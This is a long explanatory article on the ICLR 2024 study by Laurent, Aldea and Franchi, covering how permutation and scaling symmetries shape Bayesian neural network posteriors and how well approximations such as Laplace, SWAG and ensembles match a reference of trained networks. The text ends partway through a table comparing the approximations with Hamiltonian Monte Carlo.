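# Weight symmetries and the posterior of Bayesian neural networks: the ICLR 2024 study by Laurent, Aldea and Franchi

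## What is a Bayesian neural network's posterior, and what did the study ask about it?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed set of them. It predicts by averaging the predictions of many weight settings, and the settings that the training data make more plausible count for more. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior. It combines the data with an assumption made beforehand. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained thousands of image classifiers to examine what the posterior of a modern network looks like. Reordering or rescaling a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output, so the posterior contains many copies of the same function, which complicates the analysis throughout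 the study.

The averaging meets a practical need for trustworthy uncertainty estimates. For any picture, an image classifier assigns probabilities that add up to one across the classes it was trained on, with no separate output for "none of these". In ENSTA Paris' *Trustworthy AI made in ENSTA at CVPR 2024* (2024), Gianni Franchi describes a network that has learned to tell cats, dogs and birds apart and then receives a photograph of a car. He says it will probably label the car a dog, because dogs vary most in shape, and attach 90% confidence to the label. A trustworthy estimate would give low confidence here. An operator could then call in a person, put off the decision, or flag the prediction as risky, as Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) note in *Torch-Uncertainty*.

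### From one network to an average over many

Write ω for all the weights of a network and D for its training set of images x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …. The likelihood, p(D | ω), is the probability that the network with weights ω assigns to the training labels. The prior, p(ω), states which weights are credible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(ω | D) = p(D | ω) p(ω) / p(D)

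Ordinary training optimises a single ω. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so minimising it alone gives the weights that fit the labels best. Minimising the sum of cross-entropy and −log p(ω) gives the maximum a posteriori estimate, the weights at which the posterior density peaks.

Most practitioners already add such a term when they use weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, though they usually don't think of it as a prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero, with standard deviation σ for every weight, gives the same penalty, because its negative logarithm is |ω|²/2σ² plus a constant. The strength of the decay therefore determines the width of the prior. If the loss averages cross-entropy over N images and adds (λ/2)|ω|², as the standard software does, then σ² = 1/(Nλ). For their CIFAR-100 classifiers, trained on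 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes, Laurent and colleagues set λ to 0.0005, which gives σ = 0.2. They interpret the penalty as a form of Ockham's razor, a preference for simpler explanations of the data, but they adopt it mainly because practitioners use it, and hardly anyone would defend it as a considered belief about weights.

A Bayesian neural network keeps the whole posterior. To predict the label y of a new image x, it averages over every possible setting of the weights:

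p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Suppose only two networks are plausible after training on pictures of cats and dogs, and the posterior gives each a probability of one half. The table shows invented figures for three pictures.

| Picture | Network A: "dog" | Network B: "dog" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Photograph of a car | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
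| Pet, blurred beyond recognition | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two networks' predictions agree for the dog, so averaging them changes nothing. Each network alone would also make a confident prediction for the car, but they predict opposite classes. Both fit the training data equally well, and those data did not determine how to classify an image with wheels. Averaging their predictions therefore gives each class a probability of about one half.

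The blurred pet also averages 0.50, but here it is because both networks have learned that such a picture could be either animal. A third plausible network would presumably agree with them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The uncertainty about the car is epistemic, which means that it comes from limited knowledge of the right model and that more or better training data could reduce it. The averaged probability is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring how much the networks disagree. The study uses a common measure called mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, where entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. Mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the car, 1 − 1 = 0 for the blurred pet, and close to zero for the clear dog.

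The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Franchi, Lafage and colleagues (2025) point out in *Torch-Uncertainty Overview* that noise that seems irreducible may become reducible if a practitioner adds features to the data, such as readings from a second sensor. They also say that a shift between training data and real use can count as either kind, or both.

### Why nobody can compute the average

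The integral is over all of the network's weights. The smallest image classifier in the study, OptuNet, classifies handwritten digits and has 392 parameters. Trying ten values for each would mean evaluating 10³⁹² networks, each requiring a pass through the training set. The larger architecture, ResNet-18, has roughly 11 million parameters. Bayes' rule doesn't avoid this problem, because its denominator p(D) is also an integral over all weights. Without p(D), one can compare the posterior density at two points but can't say what share of the total probability lies near either.

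What remains is sampling. If one could draw M weight settings ω₁, …, ω_M from the posterior, the plain average of their predictions would approximate the integral:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, ωₘ)

The hard part is then drawing samples from the posterior. The posterior of a deep network has many separate peaks, or modes, in a space far too large to search, and finding one reveals little about the others. Researchers often treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move through the distribution, as the reference method, but on modern networks it needs more computation than the authors had available. The methods people use in practice each replace the posterior with something that takes less computation.

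Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to use. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this at prediction time, so each pass through the network uses a different subset of units and counts as a different sample. Laurent and colleagues applied it to the last layer only, which limits how much the samples can differ.

Variational inference, Laplace methods and SWAG all approximate the posterior with a Gaussian distribution, but differ in how they find its shape. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight during training. Its loss rewards fit to the data and penalizes divergence from the prior, and in its usual form it ignores correlations between weights. It is unstable in large networks, and the authors could not get it to work on TinyImageNet, the hardest of their datasets. They also varied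 how much the prior counted. With a loss averaged over images, the divergence term should in theory have a coefficient of one over the number of training images. The coefficient for the digit classifiers, 10⁻⁵, was close to that. For CIFAR-100 it was 2 × 10⁻⁹, about ten thousand times smaller than the theoretical value, so the prior had almost no influence in that test.

A Laplace method measures how sharply the loss curves around a trained network and fits a Gaussian that is narrow where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. The full matrix of curvatures was feasible to compute for OptuNet. For the ResNets, the study used only the last layer and a compressed form of its matrix. SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, doesn't need the curvature. It continues training at a high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the region they have reached, and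 fits the Gaussian to snapshots of them. The study used twenty snapshots, taken ten passes through the data apart.

Stochastic-gradient samplers don't approximate the posterior with a Gaussian. They add noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving instead of settling, and in theory the share of time the weights spend in a region approaches its posterior probability. The study includes a stochastic version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and, on the digits, a variant of Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size to each weight. Both estimate the gradient from small batches of data, which keeps the computation manageable, but they converge more slowly and may be biased.

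A deep ensemble is cruder than any of these methods but hard to beat. It averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as Bayesian. Defenders read it as a Monte Carlo estimate of the integral above, with each trained network as one draw. Critics object that training finds the bottom of a valley in the loss and misses the slopes, which also hold part of the posterior's probability, and that nothing makes the runs land in each valley as often as the posterior requires. Some theorists want to add a force that pushes the networks apart. Laurent and colleagues accept that ensembles favour the bottoms of valleys, but doubt that this does much harm when there are far more valleys than anyone could sample.

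Ensembling can also be combined with the other methods. A Laplace approximation or a SWAG Gaussian is a single-mode method because it describes the surroundings of one trained network. Fitting one around each of ten independently trained networks gives a multi-mode method. The authors ran dropout, variational inference, Laplace and SWAG in both forms.

### The study's authors and its questions

Olivier Laurent, the first author, was a doctoral student from 2022 to 2025. His advisers included Franchi, the corresponding author, and Emanuel Aldea of Paris-Saclay University. As of April 2026, Franchi's web page listed him as a professor at ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, and research director at AMIAD, the artificial intelligence agency that the French Ministry of the Armed Forces set up in 2024. He leads a group on trustworthy AI at AMIAD, and writes on the same page that he wants models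 to "know when they don't know". He told ENSTA Paris that he worries about a self-driving car meeting a wild boar on a country road. The boar fits none of the categories in the training data, so the car may drive on.

Much of his research looks for substitutes for the full posterior that take less computation. TRADI (2020), written with Aldea and others, tracks the distribution of the weights while a network trains. Packed-Ensembles (2023), on which Laurent was first author, fits several small networks inside one. In *Make Me a BNN* (2023), presented at CVPR in 2024, Franchi, Laurent and colleagues took a trained network, added random noise to its normalisation layers and retrained only those layers. With a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this took 2 hours, compared with 6.8 for an ensemble of four. It did as well as the ensemble at detecting images unlike the training data, but the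 probabilities it gave to the correct labels were no better than a single network's. The group's open-source library, Torch-Uncertainty, which Lafage and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, collects such methods and 26 measures for comparing them. Most of the experiments in the symmetry study ran on an earlier version. In the library's own tests on ImageNet, three vision transformers together classified 82.2% of images correctly, against 80.7% for one, which helps explain why other methods are measured against ensembles. But in a test on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, an ensemble of four was more accurate but less well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched its success rate less closely.

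The symmetry study examines the posterior itself rather than building approximations to it. It first asks how the symmetries affect the posterior. Suppose that network B in the example above were network A with its hidden units in another order. The two would then agree on the car as closely as on the dog, and their average for the car would be 90% confidence in a dog. With only ten or so samples, a method that kept drawing copies would miss the disagreement that signals ignorance. Little earlier work had explored whether this happens in practice, or whether rescaled copies behave like reordered ones under weight decay.

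Laurent and colleagues then asked which of the approximations comes closest to the posterior. Since nobody has the true posterior, they built a stand-in for each task from a thousand independently trained networks.

Finally, the authors asked whether approximating the posterior more closely gives better uncertainty estimates. The theory does not guarantee this, because the Gaussian prior is a convention and a faithful sample from the resulting posterior could still be confidently wrong about a car. The authors expected closer approximations to be better at detecting images unlike the training data. They tested this by showing pictures of clothing to the digit classifiers, photographs of house numbers to the CIFAR-100 classifiers, and close-ups of textures to the TinyImageNet classifiers.

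## How do reordering and rescaling hidden units change the posterior?

The example network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and applies a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output multiplies each result by the unit's outgoing weight and adds the products. If the first unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has −1 and 2, the network computes f(x) = ReLU(3x) + 2 ReLU(−x). The table shows this network and two others that compute the same function.

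| Network | First unit (in, out) | Second unit (in, out) | f(2) | f(−2) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | −1, 2 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Units swapped | −1, 2 | 3, 1 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| First unit rescaled | 6, 0.5 | −1, 2 | 6 | 4 | 41.25 |

The swap is an example of permutation symmetry. It leaves the output unchanged because each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The third network illustrates scaling symmetry. The first unit's incoming weight doubles and its outgoing weight halves, and these changes cancel because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. If a unit has a bias, the bias scales with the incoming weights. Permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, but scaling symmetry is exact only for those that satisfy the same equation as ReLU.

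For a whole layer, with incoming weights in a matrix W and outgoing weights in a matrix V, both symmetries fit on one line:

V ReLU(Wx) = (Vπᵀ) ReLU(πWx) = (VC⁻¹) ReLU(CWx)

Here π is a matrix that reorders the units and C is a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors.

The likelihood depends only on what a network computes, so reordering or rescaling hidden units leaves it unchanged. The Gaussian prior depends on the sum of squared weights, which reordering preserves but rescaling changes. Therefore, only rescaling changes how probable a network is under the posterior.

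### Reordered copies

A layer of m hidden units can be ordered in m! ways without changing the network's function. The smallest networks that Laurent and colleagues released have 15 hidden units, which gives about 1.3 × 10¹² settings of the weights for a single function. For a network with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the counts for each layer.

Some architectures allow fewer reorderings. OptuNet, the 392-parameter digit classifier, has ten channels in its second layer (a channel is the convolutional counterpart of a unit), in two groups of five that take their input from different first-layer channels. Moving a channel to the other group changes its input, so only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 reorderings preserve the output, not the 10! (3.6 million) that the rule in the study's appendix would allow. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also force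 several layers of a ResNet to share one order. Even so, the 512 channels at the end of a ResNet-18 have about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orders.

Proposition 1 of the study describes the posterior as an equal mixture of such copies. Give every network a standard form by sorting its units according to some rule, and let |Π| be the number of possible orders. Leaving scaling aside for the moment, the proposition amounts to

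p(ω | D) = (1/|Π|) Σ p_sorted(Π(ω) | D)

where the sum runs over all reorderings Π. For any given ω, only one of them sorts the units, so only one term is non-zero. The posterior therefore consists of |Π| copies of one distribution, each with the same share of the probability. The proposition extends an argument from *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2021 workshop paper by Richard Kurle and colleagues. They used symmetry to explain why variational inference tends to leave most weights at their zero-centred prior, so that the network underfits.

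The proof starts with a training run in which gradient descent takes a random start to the original network in the table. If the two units' starting weights had been swapped, every gradient would have had its entries swapped in the same way, and training would have ended at the swapped network. The starting weights in a layer are independent draws from one distribution, so the two starts are equally likely, and so are the two trained networks. This assumes that both runs use the same batches of images in the same order. When the order is random, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi average over it. The argument extends to momentum and Adam, but they expect it to fail for learned optimisers such as VeLO.

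This result is about the distribution of training endpoints, which Laurent, Aldea and Franchi call the posterior. For the posterior defined by Bayes' rule, the same symmetry can be shown more quickly. Reordering hidden units changes neither the likelihood nor a Gaussian prior that has the same width for every weight in a layer, so it can't change the posterior, which is proportional to their product. But the two distributions could share this symmetry and still differ in every other respect.

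Interchangeable units therefore have identical marginals, where a marginal is the distribution of one weight regardless of the values of the others. Suppose the posterior contained only the original and the swapped network. The incoming weight of either unit would then be 3 or −1 with equal probability, and its mean would be 1, which matches neither value. A network with every weight at its mean computes 3 ReLU(x), which is right for positive x but gives 0 instead of 4 at x = −2. A single Gaussian covering both copies would be centred on this averaged network. *Permutation Invariant Variational Posteriors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem by building the symmetry into the approximation.

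Laurent and colleagues checked the corollary on small networks trained on an energy-efficiency dataset. They compared the marginals of pairs of units with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives a low p-value if two samples seem to come from different distributions. The p-values ran from 11.5% to 55.7%, so the test detected no difference. After they rescaled and sorted the units, the p-values fell to zero, as expected, because sorting gives each position its own role. Any good sample from the posterior should have matching marginals before the units are rescaled and sorted, and they later use this property to test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

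The copies do no harm to exact prediction. They all predict the same thing, so by Proposition 5 one can integrate over the sorted networks alone and multiply by the number of orders:

p(y | x, D) = |Π| ∫_sorted p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

The trouble starts with approximations, either because they draw few samples or because they use a shape that can't fit many peaks.

The study's first experiment shows the copies that reordering creates. The authors trained 10,000 networks to separate two clouds of 200 points centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Each network had two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with nine parameters in total. They excluded the networks that failed to train, fewer than 1%, and plotted the two output weights of the rest. The plot was symmetric about its diagonal, with the main peak appearing on both sides. When the authors rescaled each hidden unit's incoming weights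 to length 3, the scattered points moved closer to the peaks. Sorting the hidden units then left only one of the two main peaks. The training recipe includes no weight decay, so the scatter shows the effect of rescaling without a Gaussian prior to limit it.

### Rescaled copies

The table's first unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, so its weight decay penalty, the sum of squares, is 9 + 1 = 10. Multiplying the incoming weight by c and dividing the outgoing weight by c changes the penalty to 9c² + 1/c². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at c = 1/√3. Both weights are then √3, and the penalty is 3 + 3 = 6.

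OptuNet's weight decay of 0.0002, with 60,000 training images, corresponds to a prior variance of 1/12. With that prior, the posterior density at (√3, √3) is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, times the density at (3, 1), even though both give exactly the same function. Removing the prior would not make the copies equally probable either, because c can be any positive number and no probability distribution is uniform over an unbounded range.

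Proposition 1 accounts for rescaling by integrating over all scale factors, but the printed formula needs two corrections. Its integrand is the density of a standard form in which the units are sorted and their incoming weights have length one. For a given ω, only one set of scale factors produces that form. An ordinary integral of a function that is non-zero at a single point is zero, so the formula needs a point mass there. It also needs a Jacobian, the factor that corrects a density when a change of coordinates stretches or shrinks volume. For example, the unit with weights 3 and 1 has a scale factor of 1/3 and an outgoing weight of 3 in standard form. Multiplying the density over these two coordinates by 1/3 gives the density over the original weights.

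The result for permutations still holds, because reordering hidden units doesn't stretch or shrink volumes in weight space. The result for scaling, once corrected, only expresses the posterior in different coordinates. It gives no information about how the probability is spread over the rescaled copies of a network.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi look for the rescaled copy of a whole network with the smallest sum of squared weights. The units' scale factors can't be chosen independently, because one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights. A weight w from unit j to unit i contributes w²cᵢ²/cⱼ² to the sum, where cᵢ and cⱼ are the units' scale factors. This term isn't convex (bowl-shaped) in the scale factors, so a search might in principle get stuck before reaching the minimum. Writing each factor as c = eᵘ turns the term into w² exp(2uᵢ − 2uⱼ). The exponential of a linear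 expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex terms, so the whole sum is convex in the new variables u.

If every unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, the cost function is strictly convex in the logarithms and has exactly one minimum (Proposition 2). Raising uᵢ and uⱼ by the same amount leaves the term between them unchanged, but the network's inputs and outputs have no scale factors, so the terms for the weights attached to them prevent the cost function from being flat in any direction.

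Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) had already posed this minimisation problem in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* and proved that the minimum is unique. Their method goes through the layers repeatedly and multiplies each unit's incoming weights by the square root of the ratio of the outgoing norm to the incoming norm. For weights of 3 and 1 that factor is √(1/3), as above. They applied one round after every training step and obtained better test accuracy. The rescaling has this effect because it changes the gradients of the next step, although it leaves the function unchanged. Laurent and colleagues don't cite this work. They used a general convex solver, which took about ten minutes to find the 7,680 scale factors of a ResNet-18. They added a measurement of how far ordinary trained networks are from the minimum.

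### Why trained networks miss the minimum

Every trained OptuNet had a larger penalty than the minimum among its equivalent networks, and the excess ranged over tens of per cent. Each therefore had infinitely many equivalents with a lower training loss, since switching to one with a smaller penalty leaves the cross-entropy unchanged.

The authors attribute this to the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a small batch of images. They trained an OptuNet for five more epochs (passes through the data) and measured how much of the gradient pointed towards the minimum. This component averaged 0.002, while the gradient's norm averaged 1.302. They think the noise in training outweighs such a small component.

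A small steady pull can outweigh large fluctuations that cancel out, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. Here the fluctuations barely interfere with the pull, because rescaling preserves the output for every image, so the cross-entropy gradient of any batch has no component in the direction of rescaling. The authors measured along the straight line to the minimum, a slightly different direction. Halfway between (3, 1) and (√3, √3), the weights are about 2.37 and 1.37. Their product is 3.23 instead of 3, so the function has changed.

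Another possible cause is that training was too short. A unit's imbalance is its squared incoming norm minus its squared outgoing norm, so a unit with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1 has an imbalance of 8. Under gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, the cross-entropy leaves the imbalance constant. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also gives this conservation law. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the imbalance by exp(−2λT), where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

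The authors trained OptuNet for 60 epochs of about 938 batches, starting with a learning rate of 0.04 and halving it twice, which gives T ≈ 1,125. With λ = 0.0002, an estimated 64% of any initial imbalance would remain at the end. This estimate assumes no momentum, since the recipe lists none for OptuNet. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and at the usual setting of 0.9 it would multiply the effective learning rate by ten and leave only about 1% of the imbalance.

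Short training can explain why imbalance persists, but probably not where it came from. If the networks started from PyTorch's default initialisation, each channel's imbalance would have been below 2, while the authors plot total costs of 100 to 240 after training. Real training takes finite steps, and each one changes the imbalance by the squared learning rate times the difference between the squared gradients on the two sides. Over OptuNet's schedule, these changes could add up to about 50 between adjacent layers if the gradient norm stayed at 1.302 and the whole gradient fell on one side. This is a rough upper bound, but large enough to matter. The imbalance may well come from noisy steps after all, with weight decay not having time to remove it.

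Longer training might not remove it either. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that each set of rescaled copies contains a single point towards which stochastic gradient descent drifts. At that point, the shrinkage from weight decay offsets the drift from gradient noise. The norms are equal there only if the noise on the two sides is equal. Otherwise some imbalance remains, and it is larger with noisier gradients and smaller with stronger weight decay.

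ResNet-18 doesn't allow a comparable test. Its batch-normalisation layers subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so multiplying a channel's incoming weights by any positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, with no adjustment to the outgoing weights. Those weights can be shrunk indefinitely, so the L2 penalty approaches a limit without reaching a minimum. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi call the problem degenerate and set these weights to zero in their calculation. The resulting penalties are far below those of the trained networks, with most of what remains in the last layers, but the architecture causes that gap.

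Batch normalisation also shows why most of the posterior's probability can lie far from the copy with the highest density. The likelihood depends only on the direction of a batch-normalised channel's incoming weights, so the length of that weight vector has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. With 4,608 incoming weights, as in the last layers of a ResNet-18, and the CIFAR-100 prior's standard deviation of 0.2, the length will be close to 0.2 × √4608 ≈ 13.6. Although the density is highest at zero, most of the probability lies near a length of 13.6 because there is vastly more volume at that distance.

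### Gaussian priors in wide networks

In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) find a looser balance between layers in the posterior than at training endpoints. They prove that, for ReLU networks without biases under a Gaussian prior, the squared norms of two adjacent layers, averaged over the posterior, differ by the prior variance times the difference in their numbers of weights. OptuNet's first two layers have 32 and 250 weights, so with a prior variance of 1/12, the second layer's average squared norm should exceed the first's by about 18. The two layers' squared norms are equal in the rescaled copy with the smallest total squared norm.

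True posterior samples would therefore also miss the minimum, but by a rough calculation they would exceed it by a few per cent, compared with tens of per cent for the trained networks. If that is right, the trained networks are a distorted sample of the posterior with respect to scale.

The Gaussian prior does not remove another kind of redundancy. A network with more units than it needs can replace a unit with weights √3 and √3 by two units with weights √1.5 and √1.5. Each new unit produces half the original output, and the sum of the squared weights is still 6. The split can also be unequal. If one unit produces a share ρ of the output, its weights are the original weights multiplied by √ρ, and the other unit's are the original weights multiplied by √(1 − ρ). All these settings have the same likelihood and the same prior density, so they form a continuous range with no peak. Kobialka and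 colleagues show that, close to this range, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which concentrates around equal splits when the units have many incoming weights. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue further symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, including groups of units whose contributions cancel.

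Because of this redundancy, the posterior of a wide network may not consist of m! isolated peaks. All the reordered copies still exist, but ranges of equally probable settings may connect them. In experiments with up to 10 million samples from 10,000 separate sampling runs, Kobialka and colleagues found that the marginals of weights in middle layers closely resembled the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were highly concentrated. Predictive performance levelled off after about 10 to 20 runs, which they take as a sign of a smooth, connected posterior. Smooth marginals are weaker evidence for this, because averaging over all the other weights can hide gaps. Marginals can also hide what the network has learned, since the same samples contained intricate correlations between weights even where each weight's marginal resembled the prior.

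## Can a thousand trained networks stand in for the posterior?

To evaluate the approximations, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi trained 1,000 networks from independent random starts for each of three tasks and treated the resulting weights as a reference sample from the posterior. They used OptuNet for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They took 100 samples from each approximation and measured how far these were from the reference. The multi-mode methods drew their samples from around ten trained networks instead of one. Each TinyImageNet network took about three hours to train on a V100 graphics processor, so that reference alone required about 3,000 processor hours.

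### Measuring the distance between two sets of networks

The study's distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that equals 1 when two weight settings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Averaging the kernel over pairs from the reference, over pairs from the approximation, and over pairs with one member from each gives

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

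If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the distance is zero. Laurent and colleagues equivalently define the distance as the largest difference, over all sufficiently smooth functions, between a function's average values under the two distributions.

If the posterior of the two-unit network from the previous section again holds only the original and its swapped copy, the first unit's incoming weight is 3 or −1 with equal probability. One approximation always gives 3, which is right for one of the two networks. Another always gives the mean, 1, which is the weight in the averaged network that computes the wrong function. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2, the similarity between 3 and −1 is 0.14. The average similarity is therefore 0.57, both within the reference and between the reference and the first approximation. For that approximation, MMD² = 0.57 + 1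 − 1.14 = 0.43, or a distance of 0.66.

| Kernel width | Distance if the weight is always 3 | Distance if the weight is always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With the wider kernel, the useless average scores as the better approximation. No single width is reliable, so Laurent, Aldea and Franchi took the median across twenty kernels, ten Gaussian and ten of a more sharply peaked kind. They also report the mean and the maximum, which rank the methods in much the same order.

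Comparing whole networks at once would have taken too much computation, so the authors calculated the distance for each layer separately and averaged the results, weighting each layer by its number of parameters. This ignores any dependence between layers. Shuffling layers among the thousand reference networks would leave the score at zero, although a network with its first layer from one training run and its second from another would classify almost nothing correctly.

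### Ten modes against one

The table gives the distances for one mode and for ten. OptuNet's are in per cent and ResNet-18's in per mille.

| Method | MNIST, OptuNet (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (‰) | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 (‰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 15.0 → 2.1 | 4.5 → 0.7 | 9.5 → 4.3 |
| Variational inference | 18.8 → 2.8 | 9.0 → 6.1 | not available |
| SWAG | 16.0 → 1.8 | 6.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 6.7 |
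| Laplace | 10.6 → 1.8 | 5.7 → 0.6 | 5.5 → 0.5 |

Ten modes are closer than one in every case, but simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gain. Suppose a method did nothing except copy K of the trained networks. Its expected squared distance from the population they came from would be 1/K of the value for a single network, for the same reason that the variance of an average falls with sample size. Going from one network to ten would cut it tenfold, even if the method had learned nothing about the posterior around each network. Laplace's distance falls by factors of 9.5 and 11 on the two ResNet tasks. (The paper defines MMD without the square, for which the expected factor would be about 3.2, so the published figures look like squared distances.)

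On this reading, SWAG and variational inference stand out on CIFAR-100. SWAG's distance falls only from 6.7 to 5.0, which implies an offset of about 4.8 that no number of extra modes would remove. For variational inference, the fall from 9.0 to 6.1 implies an offset of about 5.8. SWAG keeps training at a high learning rate after the reference networks have stopped, which probably moves its weights to regions the reference networks don't reach. Variational inference trains with a different loss, which may have the same effect. The same calculation gives dropout an offset of about 3.7 on TinyImageNet.

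Laurent, Aldea and Franchi also tried a simpler measure on MNIST, the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move a weight's values to turn one histogram into the other. Ten modes again did better than one within each method, but single-mode Laplace scored 0.3, the same as variational inference around ten networks.

### Distances after removing the symmetries

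Some of the distance might come from reordered and rescaled copies. To remove this effect, the researchers divided each unit's incoming weights by their length, except in the last layer, and sorted the units by the value of their first weight. They then measured every distance again.

The effect varied by method and dataset. On MNIST, multi-mode Laplace moved closer to the reference, from 1.8 to 0.8 per cent, but stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moved away, from 16.7 to 17.7. On CIFAR-100, multi-mode Laplace rose from 0.6 to 4.3 per mille and multi-mode dropout from 0.7 to 4.5. On TinyImageNet, Laplace rose from 0.5 to 3.1, while dropout fell from 4.3 to 1.8. SWAG's TinyImageNet values are unusable because the paper's two tables list them in opposite order.

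The sorting rule may be partly responsible. If two units have first weights of, say, 0.10 and 0.11, a little noise can reverse their order, so two networks with nearly identical units can be sorted differently. Rescaling also changes how far apart networks lie relative to the width of the kernels, so distances measured before and after it aren't strictly on the same scale. A rise or fall in distance is therefore not a reliable measure of the symmetries' contribution.

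### What the reference can't detect

Deep ensembles score 0.0 on all three tasks. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi used different networks for the ensemble and the reference, but trained both sets with the same recipe. Any recipe, even a bad one, would score zero against a reference made with that recipe. The zero shows that 1,000 networks are enough to give a stable estimate of the distribution that training produces, but not whether that distribution resembles the posterior.

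Laplace and dropout have a similar advantage on the ResNets, where the study applied them only to the last layer. That layer contains about 0.5% of ResNet-18's parameters on CIFAR-100 (51,300 of roughly 11 million) and about 0.9% on TinyImageNet. In the rest of the network, multi-mode Laplace consists of ten ordinary trained networks, so it matches the reference by construction. Dropout nearly matches it for the same reason, but its networks also used dropout in the last layer during training, which may explain the offset on TinyImageNet.

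Weighting by parameter count then hides errors in the last layer. Multi-mode Laplace has the smallest distance of the approximations on TinyImageNet, 0.5 per mille, but it classified only 37.0% of test images correctly, against 70.3% for the deep ensemble. OptuNet gives a fairer test because Laplace covered all 392 of its parameters. Laplace still did best among the single-mode methods, at 10.6 per cent, but its multi-mode score was much better, at 1.8 per cent.

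The size of the reference networks' weights is also direct evidence that these networks are not a faithful sample from the posterior over weights. As explained in the previous section, batch normalisation means that the likelihood does not depend on the length of a channel's incoming weights, so under the posterior those lengths follow the prior. The CIFAR-100 prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the squared weights of a ResNet-18 should add up to about 11 million × 0.04, or roughly 450,000. In the study's plot of trained CIFAR-100 networks, the total stays below about 3,000. The trained networks' weights are therefore at least ten times too small.

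This doesn't affect predictions, since the output doesn't depend on the lengths, and normalising the weights removes the discrepancy. But the distances measured on the original ResNet weights compare each method with something that can't be the posterior, however many networks one trains.

### The authors' defence

Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that independently trained networks are an imperfect and debatable choice, which they justify largely by the lack of a better one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point depending on how accurately the simulation conserved energy. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, because small batches would undermine the guarantee that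 makes HMC attractive.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues carried out the only run on a comparable network, using 512 of Google's TPU processors. Laurent and colleagues estimate that this took about a hundred times as much computation as their own training, even though the network, a ResNet-20 with about 275,000 parameters, was one fortieth the size of ResNet-18.

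They also doubt that HMC samples well from a posterior with many separate peaks. Regions of low probability separate the peaks, and a sampler may not cross them in any feasible time. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) also describes this difficulty. Independent training runs avoid it because each run starts from scratch.

Trained networks tend to lie near minima of the loss, but the posterior around those minima seems to matter for some purposes. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks. Adding this local structure improved results on out-of-distribution data but worsened them on data like the training set.

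### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues had released samples from three HMC chains run on CIFAR-10 photographs. Laurent and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and measured each approximation's distance from both references. All figures are percentages.

| Method | One mode, to ensemble | One mode, to HMC | Ten modes, to ensemble | Ten modes, to HMC |
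|---|---|---|---|---|
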